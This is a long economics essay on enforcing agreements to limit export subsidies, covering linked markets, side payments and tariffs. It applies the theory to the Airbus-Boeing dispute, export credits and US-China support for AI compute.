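The agreement can also survive renegotiation. If state A breaches it, state B can subsidise for one round while A subsidises neither market. B gets 30 in that round, more than the 27 it would get by forgiving the breach, and A gets 17. A could gain 3 by subsidising during its punishment, but the punishment would then restart and reduce A's payoff by 10 in the next round. Neither the breach nor subsidising during the punishment is profitable if the discount factor is at least 0.3.

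Economists first studied this kind of link between firms. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, set out conditions under which firms that meet in several markets find it easier to collude. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, illustrates their argument with two firms that set prices for identical goods. In one market, the firms can collude if their discount factor is at least 0.5. In another, where the next round is twice as far away, they need about 0.71. If cheating in either market ends collusion in both, they need only about 0.62 to collude in both. At that level, the future profit they would lose in the first market exceeds what they would gain by cheating there, and the excess helps deter cheating in the second.

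The subsidy example works in the same way. Where its firm leads, a state has no temptation to cheat and would lose 10 in every later round if the agreement collapsed. Where its firm follows, it would gain 3 in every round, starting now. The first sum outweighs the second if

10δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 0.3.

Bernheim and Whinston also found that linking identical markets does not help when everyone can see what everyone else does. Similarly, adding a second market where firm A leads would not help, because state B would get 18 from the two markets under the agreement and 24 without it. The link works only if state B would be worse off in the second market without the agreement.

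### How closely the markets have to match

The two markets need not be the same size. Suppose the second market, where firm B leads, has *k* times as many buyers, so every payoff there is *k* times as large. Under the agreement, state A gains 10 in the first market and loses 3*k* in the second, while state B loses 3 in the first and gains 10*k* in the second. Both want the agreement only if *k* is between 0.3 and about 3.3.

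State A's critical discount factor is 0.3*k*, and state B's is 0.3/*k*. If the second market is twice as large as the first (*k* = 2), state A needs a discount factor of at least 0.6 and state B only 0.15. State A is now harder to deter because it follows in the larger market. A government with a discount factor of 0.95 can keep the agreement over almost the whole range.

Linking markets can work under a weaker condition than the one Balboa and colleagues give, which is that each government's firm must lead in some markets and follow in others. The second market could be one where the firms move simultaneously, since either state can punish there. If an agreement covers both this market and the original one, the following state gets 9 + 16 = 25 per round by complying. If it cheats in both, it gets 30 in that round and 12 + 11.52 = 23.52 in each later round. Its critical discount factor is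 about 0.77, which is high but plausible for governments that respond within a year or two. If the simultaneous-move market is twice as large, the critical discount factor falls to 0.54.

Finding a second market may be difficult when one country's firms lead nearly everywhere. Balboa and colleagues suggest that leaders tend to come from countries that invent new products, or from countries whose tastes and culture are similar to the buyers'. An inventive country could move first in many industries at once. Leads based on familiarity with buyers are more likely to be spread between countries, since each country has neighbours it knows well.

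Linking markets also makes mistakes more damaging. Thomas considers two markets in which firms cannot tell a rival's price cut from a fall in demand. Each market has a one-in-four chance of a bad result. The probability that collusion breaks down in both is 1/16 if the firms treat the markets separately, but 7/16 if a bad result in either market ends collusion in both.

A government can detect an export subsidy more easily than those firms can detect a price cut, but the two governments may disagree about whether a tax break or a cheap loan counts as a subsidy. Suppose such a dispute wrongly ends the linked agreement for good with probability *x* in each round. The condition for keeping the agreement becomes δ(1 − *x*) ≥ 0.3, so even frequent disputes would not make cheating attractive to patient governments. But if *x* is 0.1, the agreement would last only about ten rounds on average. A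 punishment that ends after one round would therefore be much safer than a permanent one.

Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, argues that taxes, managers' incentives and imperfect financial markets often make a firm value extra profit less when it is already doing well. When they do, meeting in several markets always helps firms collude. Similarly, linking markets may make a government easier to deter if it finds losing ground in two industries at once especially painful. But linking could not deter a state that follows in every market, because the collapse of the agreements would leave it better off in all of them.

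### Paying the following state to abstain

If the leading state has no suitable second market, it can offer the following state money. The agreement is worth 10 a round to the leading state and costs the following state 3, so a payment can leave both better off. In the linked markets, each state gives up a subsidy, rather than money, in return for the other's restraint.

Suppose the leading state pays *T* at the end of each round in which the following state has not subsidised. The following state gets 9 + *T* by complying and 12 by subsidising, so it complies if *T* is at least 3. It does not need to be patient, because it loses the payment in the same round it cheats.

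The leading state is the one that has to be patient. Once the round is over, it has already had the benefit of its rival's restraint and could keep the money. If it does, the following state subsidises from then on. Not paying saves *T* now and costs 10 − *T* in every later round, so the leading state pays if

*T* ≤ δ(10 − *T*)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to *T* ≤ 10δ.

Some payment satisfies both governments whenever the discount factor δ is at least 0.3. When δ is 0.5, for instance, any payment from 3 to 5 satisfies both.

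The states could also agree that the leading state pays at the start of the round. The following state might then take the money and subsidise anyway, so *T* has to be at least 3/δ to prevent this. The leading state now gets the benefit after it pays, so it will pay up to 10. At a discount factor of 0.5, the payment has to be between 6 and 10. Paying in advance requires a larger payment, but the lowest workable discount factor is still 0.3.

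Withholding a payment is a more believable threat than a costly subsidy because it saves the punisher money, and it is also easier to get through a legislature. A payment of 3 a round is small compared with the 27 the treasury would spend on the one-round punishment described earlier, though the payment recurs every round. Even if raising a unit of public money costs the leading state 1.56 units, the state would make the smallest workable payment with a discount factor of only about 0.47.

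The following firm is harder to satisfy, because it loses 27 when the subsidies stop. The 24 that its government saves and a payment of 3 from the leading state just compensate it. A lump sum that did not depend on output would leave the firm's decisions unchanged, but other governments might reasonably suspect a disguised export subsidy.

*Exchanging tariffs with rules in trade agreements* describes how a country can exchange access to its large market for changes in another country's regulations. A leading state could similarly offer lower tariffs, rather than cash, in return for an end to subsidies, and raise tariffs again if the subsidies resume.

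One objection is that payment rewards a government for threatening to subsidise. A payment of exactly 3 rewards it little, since the following state ends up with the same 12 it could get by subsidising, but a larger payment leaves it better off. Other governments could also start subsidising, or appear ready to, so that they are paid to stop.

The leading state may not know how much the following state would gain from a subsidy. If each unit of public money costs the following state 1.2 units to raise, for instance, subsidising improves its payoff by only 0.6. A payment of 0.5 would be enough to stop it, because each unit it receives saves it 1.2 units in the cost of raising taxes. But the following state could claim that it raises money more cheaply and ask for 3. The leading state would lose about 3.8 a round from the subsidy, so a patient government might well agree to pay six times what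 is necessary.

Payment also raises a legal difficulty, because the WTO already prohibits export subsidies on manufactured goods. Paying a member to obey that rule suggests that obedience is optional, and members that now comply without payment may ask to be paid too. These problems do not rule out payment, but they are a good reason to prefer a reciprocal exchange over cash where one is available, because a government then has to give something up to get anything.

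### Tariffs in the punisher's own market

A government can also respond to a subsidy with a countervailing tariff, an extra duty on the subsidised import. *Export Subsidies and Countervailing Tariffs* (Collie 1990) models this response in three steps. The exporting government first sets its subsidy, knowing that the tariff will depend on it. The importing government then sets its tariff, and finally the firms simultaneously choose their output for the importing country's market.

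We can apply this to the running example by moving the sales into state A's own market. State A now cares about its consumers and tariff revenue as well as its firm's profit. With no foreign subsidy, its best tariff is 4 per unit. If that tariff never changed, state B would pay a subsidy of 1, which would raise its payoff from 1.78 to 2. But state A's best tariff rises by a third of any subsidy, so a subsidy of 1 would cut state B's payoff to about 1.38. State B does best by taxing its exports at 0.3 per unit, which leads state A to lower its tariff slightly.

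Collie finds that this is the usual result when the importer responds only with a tariff. The importer's best tariff offsets only part of the subsidy, but it usually removes the exporter's profit-shifting reason to subsidise. The importer gains from any subsidy the exporter does pay, through cheaper goods and more tariff revenue, so its retaliation is credible without a repeated game.

The result depends on which policies the importer uses. If it subsidises its own producers as well as setting a tariff, it responds to the foreign subsidy partly by cutting that support, which helps the foreign firm. Collie shows that in that case the exporter's best subsidy is zero with linear demand and positive with non-linear demand. He considers the tariff-only case more relevant because governments generally respond with tariffs alone.

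In Collie's model the firms move simultaneously, but the tariff also works when the importer's firm leads. In the example, state A's best tariff is then about 3.16. State B would pay a subsidy of 0.84 if the tariff were fixed, but it prefers an export tax of about 0.07 when it expects state A to adjust the tariff in response. A leading state can therefore deter subsidies on goods sold in its own market, even though its own subsidies are useless there. Unlike a subsidy, a tariff taxes the foreign firm directly and collects revenue from it.

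In the third-market model, however, the leading state has no imports to put a tariff on, and the buyers' government has no interest in enforcing the exporters' agreement.

The leading state can still use its own market as the second market in a linked agreement. Suppose firm A leads both in the third country and at home, the two markets are the same size, and state B has no home market for the good. State A promises to charge no tariff, and state B promises not to subsidise in either market. State B then gets 18 from the two markets in each round. Cheating in both would give it 24 for one round, but a return to tariffs and subsidies would leave it with about 12.3 in every later round, so its critical discount factor is about 0.51.

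State A has to forgo its tariff, which would bring it 5.9 in the first round. To do so, it needs a discount factor of about 0.62. It would prefer the tariff to the agreement if its home market were more than about 1.6 times the size of the third market.

### Why tariff wars deter more than subsidy wars

*Trade agreements when profits matter* (Mrázová, 2010) compares an agreement that allows countries to use only import tariffs with one that allows only export subsidies. In the model, each country has one firm and its own consumers, and every firm sells in every country. If any country breaks the agreement, all countries permanently return to setting the permitted policy in their own interest.

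She finds that the tariff war is always worse for the countries than the subsidy war. A tariff lowers the price that foreign firms receive and also shifts sales to the home firm, so a government has two reasons to raise it. Cutting an export subsidy gets a better price for the country's exports but loses sales to rivals, so governments don't cut their subsidies as far as they raise their tariffs.

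A harsher war makes the agreement easier to enforce, but the temptation to cheat may be larger as well. For identical goods, Mrázová's formulas give these critical discount factors:

| Number of countries | Only tariffs allowed | Only subsidies allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

The tariff-only agreement is easier to keep than the subsidy-only agreement once there are at least three countries, and its advantage grows with their number. This minimum rises as goods become less alike, to four countries at a similarity of 0.5 and ten at 0.1. For completely unrelated goods, the subsidy-only agreement is easier to keep, at 0.67 compared with 0.75, because firms have no sales to take from each other.

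Mrázová also considers countries that can introduce the second policy after a breach. In a tariff war, no country would want to add export subsidies, because the others would respond with higher tariffs and collect much of the subsidy money. In a subsidy war, a country may well want to add tariffs. An agreement that allows only tariffs is therefore less likely to turn into a conflict over both.

Mrázová sees this as a reason for trade agreements to ban export subsidies and leave tariffs available. In the published version (Mrázová 2024), she concludes a little more cautiously that a ban on subsidies "tends to be" easier to enforce than a ban on tariffs. Her model has identical countries and firms that move simultaneously, so it does not directly address the leading state's problem. But the first row of the table is a reason not to assume that tariffs always work better when only two states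 are involved.

Subsidies to import-competing industries can also affect enforcement. Saure (2009) studies two countries that can use tariffs and production subsidies but have no outside court to enforce their agreement. When each country is only just willing to comply, the best agreement sets production subsidies in those industries to zero. This holds even in competitive markets, where there are no profits to shift.

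### States too small to retaliate

A tariff is a weak threat from a country that imports little. In the linked example with a home market, the third market is worth 3 a round to a following state that subsidises. If the leading state's home market is less than about a third as large as the third market, the following state loses less than 3 a round when it loses free access to that home market. The agreement would then fail however patient the states were. A small country's tariff may also hurt mainly its own consumers, because its purchases hardly affect the price foreign exporters charge.

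WTO rules let an injured member withdraw concessions equivalent to those it has lost, but this right is of little use to a member with little to withdraw. *Sustainable Cooperation in International Trade* (Mei 2020) estimates how much this matters for tariffs, using a model of nine large economies (counting the EU and the South American bloc Mercosur as one each) and the rest of the world, with 33 industries and data for 2007. Every economy in the model could gain by raising its tariffs if the others did not respond, with gains ranging from 1.1 per cent of real expenditure for Mercosur to 4.5 per cent for Canada.

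The prospect of a full tariff war deters every government, even at very low discount factors. But if the others raise their tariffs only to the maximum rates they have agreed in the WTO, the punishment deters no government, however patient. A government that has decided to ignore the rules may therefore have little to fear from governments that follow them.

Mei also compares punishment by all the other countries with punishment by the victim alone. When only the victim retaliates, existing tariffs are no longer sustainable, because countries gain by raising tariffs against their weakest trading partners. This supports Giovanni Maggi's 1999 argument for involving third countries in enforcement. Mei adds that removing the WTO from the model generally has little effect on overall welfare, so the weakest countries' problem does not cause a large loss for the world.

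Joint pressure has some precedent. Mrázová cites a 1951 dispute over illegal American dairy quotas, in which the other GATT members threatened even the collapse of the agreement. But small states would find it harder to form such a coalition against an export subsidy, because it benefits the countries that buy from the offender, while a tariff hurts those that sell to it. A small leading state could expect help mainly from other exporters of the same good, and some of those may be following states that want to subsidise too.

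## What happened to subsidy agreements in practice

The market for large civil aircraft (planes with 100 or more seats) is the closest real market to the sequential-move model. American firms dominated it through the 1960s. Airbus began work in December 1970 as a consortium of European manufacturers, with heavy support from their governments. If the model fits, the United States is the leading state, and it should gain nothing by subsidising, want its rival's subsidies to stop, and struggle to stop them.

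The American government struggled to act against Airbus's subsidies. When Airbus began selling planes in the United States in the late 1970s, the government considered a countervailing duty. American airlines, which stood to gain from Airbus's aggressive selling, argued successfully against it, according to GAO's *International Trade* (1994), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. In the 1980s the government repeatedly considered trade action, but American manufacturers objected because they sold many planes in Europe and feared that European governments would retaliate, for instance through fewer orders from European airlines.

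It is less clear that the United States paid no subsidies. A study commissioned by the European side estimated that American manufacturers received $18 billion to $22 billion in indirect support between 1976 and 1990, through military and space research and the tax system. A study for the US Department of Commerce put the net support committed to Airbus at $13.1 billion. Each side disputed the other's figure, and a US trade agency concluded that nobody could measure indirect support accurately until the two sides agreed on what to count. Much of the American money had a military purpose. A leading state that values its industry for more than profit has a reason to subsidise it, so American support would not refute the zero-subsidy result even if the higher figures were right.

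The order of moves is uncertain as well. Boeing entered the industry first, but in the model it must also commit its output before Airbus in each round. Airbus launched its A320 in 1984 against established American aircraft, and every later aircraft gave either firm a new chance to move first. The Commerce Department study also concluded that Airbus would not have been commercially viable without government support. If so, the subsidies created a competitor, whereas in the model both firms already exist and a subsidy only shifts sales between them.

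### What the two sides agreed in 1992

Talks on aircraft subsidies began in 1986 and broke down in early 1991. That May the United States challenged Airbus's subsidies as a whole under the GATT. It had already challenged a German scheme that protected Airbus's German partner from exchange-rate losses, and it won that narrower case in January 1992. The European Commission refused to accept the ruling, but Germany had ended the scheme on 1 January. The United States suspended the broader case in return for new talks, and the two sides signed an agreement in July.

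The *European Union Agreement On Trade In Large Civil Aircraft*, reproduced by the US government's Enforcement and Compliance unit, banned new government support for producing aircraft but allowed support for developing them, up to 33 per cent of a programme's cost. Governments had to charge interest of at least their own borrowing rate on support for the first 25 per cent of the cost, and at least one percentage point more on the other 8 per cent. The manufacturer had to repay the money within 17 years through a royalty on each plane. The agreement also capped the yearly benefit from indirect support, such as government research, at 3 per cent of the industry's civil aircraft sales or 4 per cent of any one firm's.

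Suppose a new aircraft costs $10 billion to develop and the manufacturer expects to sell 600. Airbus had previously received about 75 per cent of its development costs, or $7.5 billion in this case. The agreement cut the maximum to $3.3 billion. A fifth of the repayments would be due by the 240th delivery and 70 per cent by the 510th.

Such a loan is quite different from the export subsidy in the model, which lowers the cost of selling each extra unit. The loan makes it easier to launch an aircraft, but the royalty raises the manufacturer's cost for each extra plane. The loan also moves risk to taxpayers, who may not get their money back if the plane sells badly. The production support that the agreement banned was much closer to the model's subsidy.

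The agreement seems to have raised prices. Irwin and Pavcnik (2004), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, estimated how demand for wide-body aircraft depends on their prices and features, then inferred manufacturers' costs under several assumptions about how the firms compete. They found that prices rose by about 3.7 per cent after the agreement, as they would expect if losing subsidies had raised the cost of producing another plane by about 5 per cent.

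This is good evidence that the agreement had some effect, although comparing prices before and after 1992 may also pick up other changes in the industry, which was then in a deep slump. We can't tell from the price rise who moved first, because in the running example ending the subsidies raises the price whether one firm leads (by 1) or both move at once (by 1.6).

### How they meant to enforce it

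American officials told GAO that Europe had accepted limits on future support in return for protection of its past support and an American promise not to pursue the general GATT complaint. On this account, the leading state obtained restraint by giving up a legal threat. European officials described the exchange differently, as limits on direct support in return for limits on indirect support, which would make it a bargain between two subsidisers.

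Europe may not have given up much. GAO cites the economist Laura Tyson's view that an agreement was possible partly because Airbus had by then won enough of the market to need far less government support.

The agreement had no court or arbitrator. The governments promised to consult at least twice a year and to try to settle any dispute within three months. While the agreement lasted, neither would start a trade case of its own against support that complied with the rules. A government that thought the other had broken the rules could end the agreement, but the text provided no smaller penalty.

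The United States and the European side were soon arguing over compliance with their aircraft agreement. In March 1993 the European side estimated that the United States might have exceeded the limit on indirect support in 1992. Four months later the United States reported that its manufacturers had received no identifiable benefits from such support. The two sides also disagreed about what counted as production support. The United States could not check whether governments had softened the terms of Airbus's earlier loans, because it had no list of those terms. GAO considered the agreement's long-term future uncertain because the agreement depended on good faith.

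These arguments are a problem for any trigger strategy. The model assumes that both governments see every subsidy and recognise it as one, but here each government could sincerely believe it was complying and the other was not. If ending the agreement is the only penalty, a government must choose between tolerating a suspected breach and giving up everything the agreement still achieves.

The agreement nevertheless lasted twelve years. On 6 October 2004 the United States gave notice that it was ending the agreement and filed a complaint at the WTO the same day. The European Union (EU) responded with a complaint about Boeing's subsidies and argued that the termination was invalid because the agreement required a year's notice or proof of a violation. By that decade Airbus was delivering more planes than its American rivals, according to *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (Rogelberg,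 2026). A deal that protected past support and allowed new loans must have looked worse to Washington than it had when Airbus was small.

### Fifteen years to a tariff

The law firm Baker McKenzie reported that the WTO did not authorise the United States to retaliate until October 2019, when it allowed countermeasures on up to about $7.5 billion of trade a year because the EU and some of its members had failed to remove subsidies that cost Boeing sales. The EU replied in EEAS's *EU Statement at the Special DSB Meeting* (2019) that a decision in its own case about Boeing was on the way. A WTO arbitrator later allowed the EU to retaliate against almost $4 billion of American trade a year.

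The tariffs fell mostly on goods that had nothing to do with aircraft. EUbusiness gives the details:

| | US tariffs on EU goods | EU tariffs on US goods |
|---|---|---|
| Value of trade affected | $7.5 billion | $4 billion |
| Product categories | 19 | 130 |
| Rate on aircraft | 15% | 15% |
| Rate on other goods | 25% | 25% |
| Duties that importers paid | $2.2 billion | $1.1 billion |

The American list included wine, spirits and cheese, and the European one nuts, tobacco, handbags and tractors. The punishment therefore worked by linking markets. French winemakers, for example, had received none of Airbus's money but now had a reason to want the dispute settled. Neither government seems to have relied on the threat of renewed subsidies. The United States used lawsuits, tariffs and its right to leave the agreement. Europe used a lawsuit and tariffs of its own, and for many years also benefited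 from the American manufacturers' fear of losing European orders.

The leading state's choice of tariffs is only weak evidence for the zero-subsidy result. A leading state whose own subsidies are a poor threat would be expected to choose tariffs, but Europe, the supposed following state, chose them too. A simpler explanation is that WTO law authorises tariffs, but not subsidies, as retaliation.

The delay mattered more than the size of the tariffs. In the running example, the following state gains 3 a year by cheating. Suppose retaliation would cost it 10 a year, but would start only after 15 years and last for two. At a discount rate of about 5 per cent a year, the gains would be worth about 32 and the punishment about 9, so the state would cheat even though the yearly penalty is more than three times the yearly gain. The real tariffs also came late and were short-lived. In June 2021, 20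 months after the first authorisation, the two sides agreed to suspend them for five years.

Governments probably responded to the threat of tariffs long before anyone paid them, since the German scheme ended in 1992 without any retaliation, and governments may have kept other subsidies smaller than they would have liked. But the threat did not stop governments on either side of the Atlantic from giving support that the WTO found unlawful.

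### The truce and the Airbus loan

The 2021 truce kept the threat of tariffs in place. USTR (2021), the office of the US Trade Representative, announced that the two sides had suspended their tariffs and agreed on principles for financing aircraft. Katherine Tai, who then headed the office, said the tariffs would stay suspended as long as the terms were upheld, as The Star (2021) reported. This is almost a textbook trigger strategy, with tariffs on other goods as the punishment. Its great advantage over the 1992 agreement was that both sides had already won their cases and would not have to wait another 15 years. Tai also said that they still had to deal with subsidies already paid, so the truce did not undo the gains from them.

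The suspension took effect on 11 July 2021 and was due to last five years. Euronews (2026) reported in June that the two sides had not yet announced an extension, and that the Trump administration planned to decide in July whether to act on the aircraft disputes. The EU backed an extension later that month, and GDN Online described the renewed truce as indefinite.

An indefinite truce is more convenient for business, but a government that wants to punish now has to decide to bring tariffs back and take the blame for doing so. Under the five-year truce, tariffs could return simply because nobody had agreed to prevent it.

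The first test came on 29 June, four days after the EU backed the extension, when the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, announced its largest-ever corporate loan, about $3.4 billion, to Airbus. Boeing wrote to the American government asking it to demand a full account of the loan's terms, according to The Standard's *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*. American manufacturers had asked their government to hold back in the 1980s, but this time Boeing reported a suspected breach, as the theory expects a rival firm to do.

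US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said on 26 October that his office still had no details of the loan and warned that it could violate the truce. In the same statement, quoted in RTTNews' *US-EU Trade Deal At Risk Over EIB Loan To Airbus* (2026), he described the truce as a pause in US tariffs in exchange for a mutual promise to finance manufacturers on market terms. An EU spokesperson replied the next day that Brussels remained "fully committed" to the truce, according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026). By the end of October, the United States had issued warnings but had not restored the tariffs.

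The dispute is over the interest rate and the other terms of the loan. A loan at the market rate contains no subsidy, however large it is. A rate one percentage point below the market would save Airbus about $34 million a year while the whole sum is outstanding. Tariffs of 15 to 25 per cent on $7.5 billion of imports would bring in more than $1 billion a year if trade did not fall. The threatened tariffs are therefore easily large enough to deter a below-market loan of this size, but they are a very heavy response to a breach that the United States cannot yet prove.

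Both governments also have reasons to avoid a fight over aircraft. On 9 July President Trump decided against new tariffs on commercial aircraft, engines and parts, and instead ordered negotiations to strengthen the supply chain (Desrochers 2026, *Trump decides against tariffs on aircraft and parts*). That decision was separate from the one about the truce, but it suggests that the administration saw some harm in taxing the industry it wanted to protect.

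The dispute has meanwhile spread beyond aircraft. In July, USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* listed the loan alongside EU fines on Google and actions against the company under Europe's digital rules. Rogelberg reports that the dispute could endanger the wider trade deal that set American tariffs on the EU at 15 per cent. If that deal collapsed, the tariff could rise to 30 per cent and the EU could retaliate against more than $100 billion of American goods. Linking these issues gives Europe more to lose if it breaks the aircraft truce, but it also means that a misunderstanding about one loan, or a disagreement about Google, could end a truce that both sides would rather keep.

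### Export credits and the right to match

Governments also help their exporters win sales by lending to foreign buyers or guaranteeing the buyers' loans. When this credit is cheap, it subsidizes the sale. Since 1978 a group of mostly rich countries has limited such credit through the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits, negotiated at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Arrangement sets minimum interest rates and fees and maximum repayment periods. It is a gentlemen's agreement that no court enforces.

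Its members rely on notification and matching. A government that wants to offer certain unusually generous terms has to tell the others first, in many cases at least ten days before it commits itself. Any other member may then offer the same terms to the same customer. This response is proportionate because it copies the original offer and applies only to that sale. It also comes before the customer has signed, so the generous government may gain nothing even in the first round.

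In the running example, the following state's payoff rises from 9 to 11.25 if it pays a subsidy of 2 and the leading state pays nothing. If the leading state matches the subsidy before the firms produce, the following state's payoff is only 5.25. The following state loses from any subsidy that the leading state fully matches, so a certain and immediate match would deter it however impatient it was.

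The Arrangement allows countries to match a subsidy but doesn't require them to. The rule gives the leading state time to respond, but matching the subsidy of 2 would cost it 2, so it would still prefer not to. A real export-credit agency may be more willing to match, because customers often buy a power plant or a fleet of aircraft from a single supplier, and a country that doesn't match loses the whole order. We therefore can't infer from the Arrangement's record whether a leading state in the model would carry out its threat.

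Matching also depends on knowing what the rival has offered. China became one of the world's largest providers of export credit without joining the Arrangement, so it has no duty to notify anyone of its terms. Members may match a non-member's terms, but they often have to learn those terms from the customer, who has an incentive to exaggerate. The United States, China and other large lenders began talks on a broader set of rules in 2012 but suspended the talks in 2020 without an agreement.

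The members responded partly by competing harder. In 2019 the US Congress told the Export-Import Bank, the American export-credit agency, to set up a programme to compete with Chinese terms. In 2023 the members of the Arrangement loosened their rules to allow repayment periods of up to 22 years for climate-friendly projects and 15 years for most others. Chinese competition was only one reason, since clean-energy projects often need long loans. But the change illustrates a limit of any agreement that covers only some exporters. Members lose business to outsiders when they limit the terms they offer, and they can't use the agreement to punish countries that never joined it.

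### Whether subsidies provoke subsidies

Aircraft and export credits attracted attention because governments had quarrelled over them. *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data* (Evenett, Jakubik, Martín and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of products. Its dataset, the New Industrial Policy Observatory, records what governments did during 2023 to favour particular industries, which instruments they used and what reasons they gave. Subsidies were the most common kind among the more than 2,500 measures recorded.

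One study found that when China, the EU or the United States subsidised a product, there was a 74 per cent chance that another of the three would subsidise the same product within a year. In the study's regressions, governments were also more likely to act in sectors where others had acted before. The researchers read this as a sign of tit-for-tat.

Whether the 74 per cent is strong evidence of retaliation depends on how often these governments would have subsidised the product anyway. Suppose that neither of the other two retaliates, but each has a 49 per cent chance of subsidising the product in any year for reasons of its own. The chance that at least one of them does so is then 1 − 0.51², which is also 74 per cent. The three economies favour many of the same industries, such as semiconductors and clean energy, and they faced the same supply shortages at about the same time. A subsidy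 that follows a rival's by a few months may have been in preparation for years. The regressions are more informative than the raw percentage, but a shared cause could produce the same correlation.

Another difficulty with reading the figure as support for the theory is that, in the simultaneous-move market, a government's best subsidy falls when its rival's rises, and a leading state's best subsidy stays at zero. So if one subsidy does cause another, single-round profit-shifting does not explain why. The second government may be punishing the first, as in a trigger strategy, or it may want something besides profit.

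The governments' explanations support the second possibility. They cited strategic competitiveness most often, and increasingly cited climate policy, secure supplies and national security. Governments may give whatever reason sounds best. But a government that subsidises a factory because it fears depending on a rival will probably keep paying whether or not the rival stops, and it gains much less from a promise of mutual restraint than it would in the model.

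## Whether the logic applies to AI compute subsidies

AI compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. It depends on specialised chips, data centres and a great deal of electricity, and governments now support all three. The main rivals are the United States and China. *Geopolitics of AI*, a web page by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

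In the model, a firm leads only if it commits its output first, so these large US shares don't by themselves show that the United States is the leading state. A firm could also have a large share because its costs are much lower, and unless it also moved first, its government might prefer a subsidy war to an agreement.

### Whether American firms commit first

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. The companies' spending is a real commitment because they pay for chips and buildings before they know what customers will pay for the output.

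Rivals can also see much of it in advance. A note by the Federal Reserve (2026) charts planned AI computing clusters through 2030 but leaves out China because too little is known about its plans. A following firm can respond only to output it can see, so this difference in openness is some evidence that American firms lead.

However, the commitment doesn't last long. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, chips sold in the past year account for 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold. A company that is ahead today has to make a larger commitment next year to stay ahead.

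The gap is widest in chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and Huawei is its main Chinese rival. Epoch AI compares them for 2026, using Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, as the unit of computing power:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced or sold | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100 equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |
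| Peak speed of a flagship chip, in petaflops | 2 | 13.5 |
| Approximate price of that chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei's main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If Huawei relied only on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei could not make many more chips in response to a per-chip subsidy, so the subsidy would mostly raise its profit. A subsidy for memory factories could raise output, but only after some years.

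Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, are more worried about Huawei. They expect China's existing chip-printing machines to be able to make millions of high-end logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, in 2026. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, since Huawei's main AI chips use two dies each and 1.5 million chips would need about 3 million dies. The disagreement is about whether Huawei can get enough memory for the dies.

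The running example suggests that a state this far behind can gain little by shifting profit. Suppose the following firm's costs are so high that, without subsidies, it sells only 4 per cent as much as the leading firm. The following state's best subsidy then doubles its firm's sales, from 0.31 to 0.62 units, but raises the state's payoff by only about 0.03, while the leading state loses about 1.6. China would hardly spend large sums on chips for such a small return, so it must expect either to catch up or to gain something other than export profit.

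The model also assumes that a firm cuts its output when its rival produces more, because the extra output lowers the price. Demand for AI chips currently exceeds supply. When both firms can sell everything they make, extra output from one does not drive the other out of the market, and a subsidy does not shift profit from one to the other. The model may apply better once supply catches up.

### What governments pay for

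The largest direct American subsidies go to chip factories. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and created a 25 per cent tax credit for investment in chip factories, which Congress raised to 35 per cent in 2025. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already awarded.

The United States is behind in chip manufacturing. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026). American factory subsidies therefore resemble those of a following state, with Taiwan as the leader. Direct federal support seems much smaller in chip design and cloud computing, where American firms are ahead. This roughly matches the model's prediction, but the US government's fear of losing access to Taiwanese factories in a war could alone explain the subsidies.

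Many American states also support data centres by exempting their equipment from sales tax. At a rate of 6 per cent, the exemption saves about $2,400 on a $40,000 chip. States offer these exemptions largely to compete with one another for data centres, so the exemptions may affect where in the country a company builds more than how much it builds.

The United States also taxes some chip exports. In January 2026 it imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the country on their way to foreign customers, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Since Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and must pass through the United States before going to China, the tariff works like an export tax. A leading state in the model would choose such a tax if other revenue were expensive to raise. In the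 running example, if a unit of revenue costs 1.17 units and the rival pays no subsidy, the best tax is about 0.76 per unit. So the American record fits "zero is best" only loosely, and some of the departures from zero are taxes rather than subsidies.

China relies more on public funds. According to King's College London, its new National Venture Capital Guidance Fund is worth around $138 billion and invests in AI, semiconductors and quantum computing, and provincial governments run many other funds alongside private investors. The third phase of China's national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Beijing's city government also provides 100 million yuan a year in compute subsidies to firms offering large AI models, as *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) mentions, but that is only about $14 million.

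The subsidy from a fund depends on how far its return falls below the market return, so the fund's size alone is a poor measure of it. If the $138 billion fund earned a market return, there would be no subsidy. If it were fully invested and accepted a return five percentage points below the market, the subsidy would be $6.9 billion a year.

Cheaper electricity is closer to the subsidy in the model. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for some large data centres that used domestic chips. The discount makes each extra Chinese chip cheaper to run, so it raises demand for Huawei's products, but mainly inside China. The model's subsidy instead takes sales from a rival abroad. The electricity discount would help Chinese chips abroad only indirectly, for instance if greater production at home lowered Huawei's costs.

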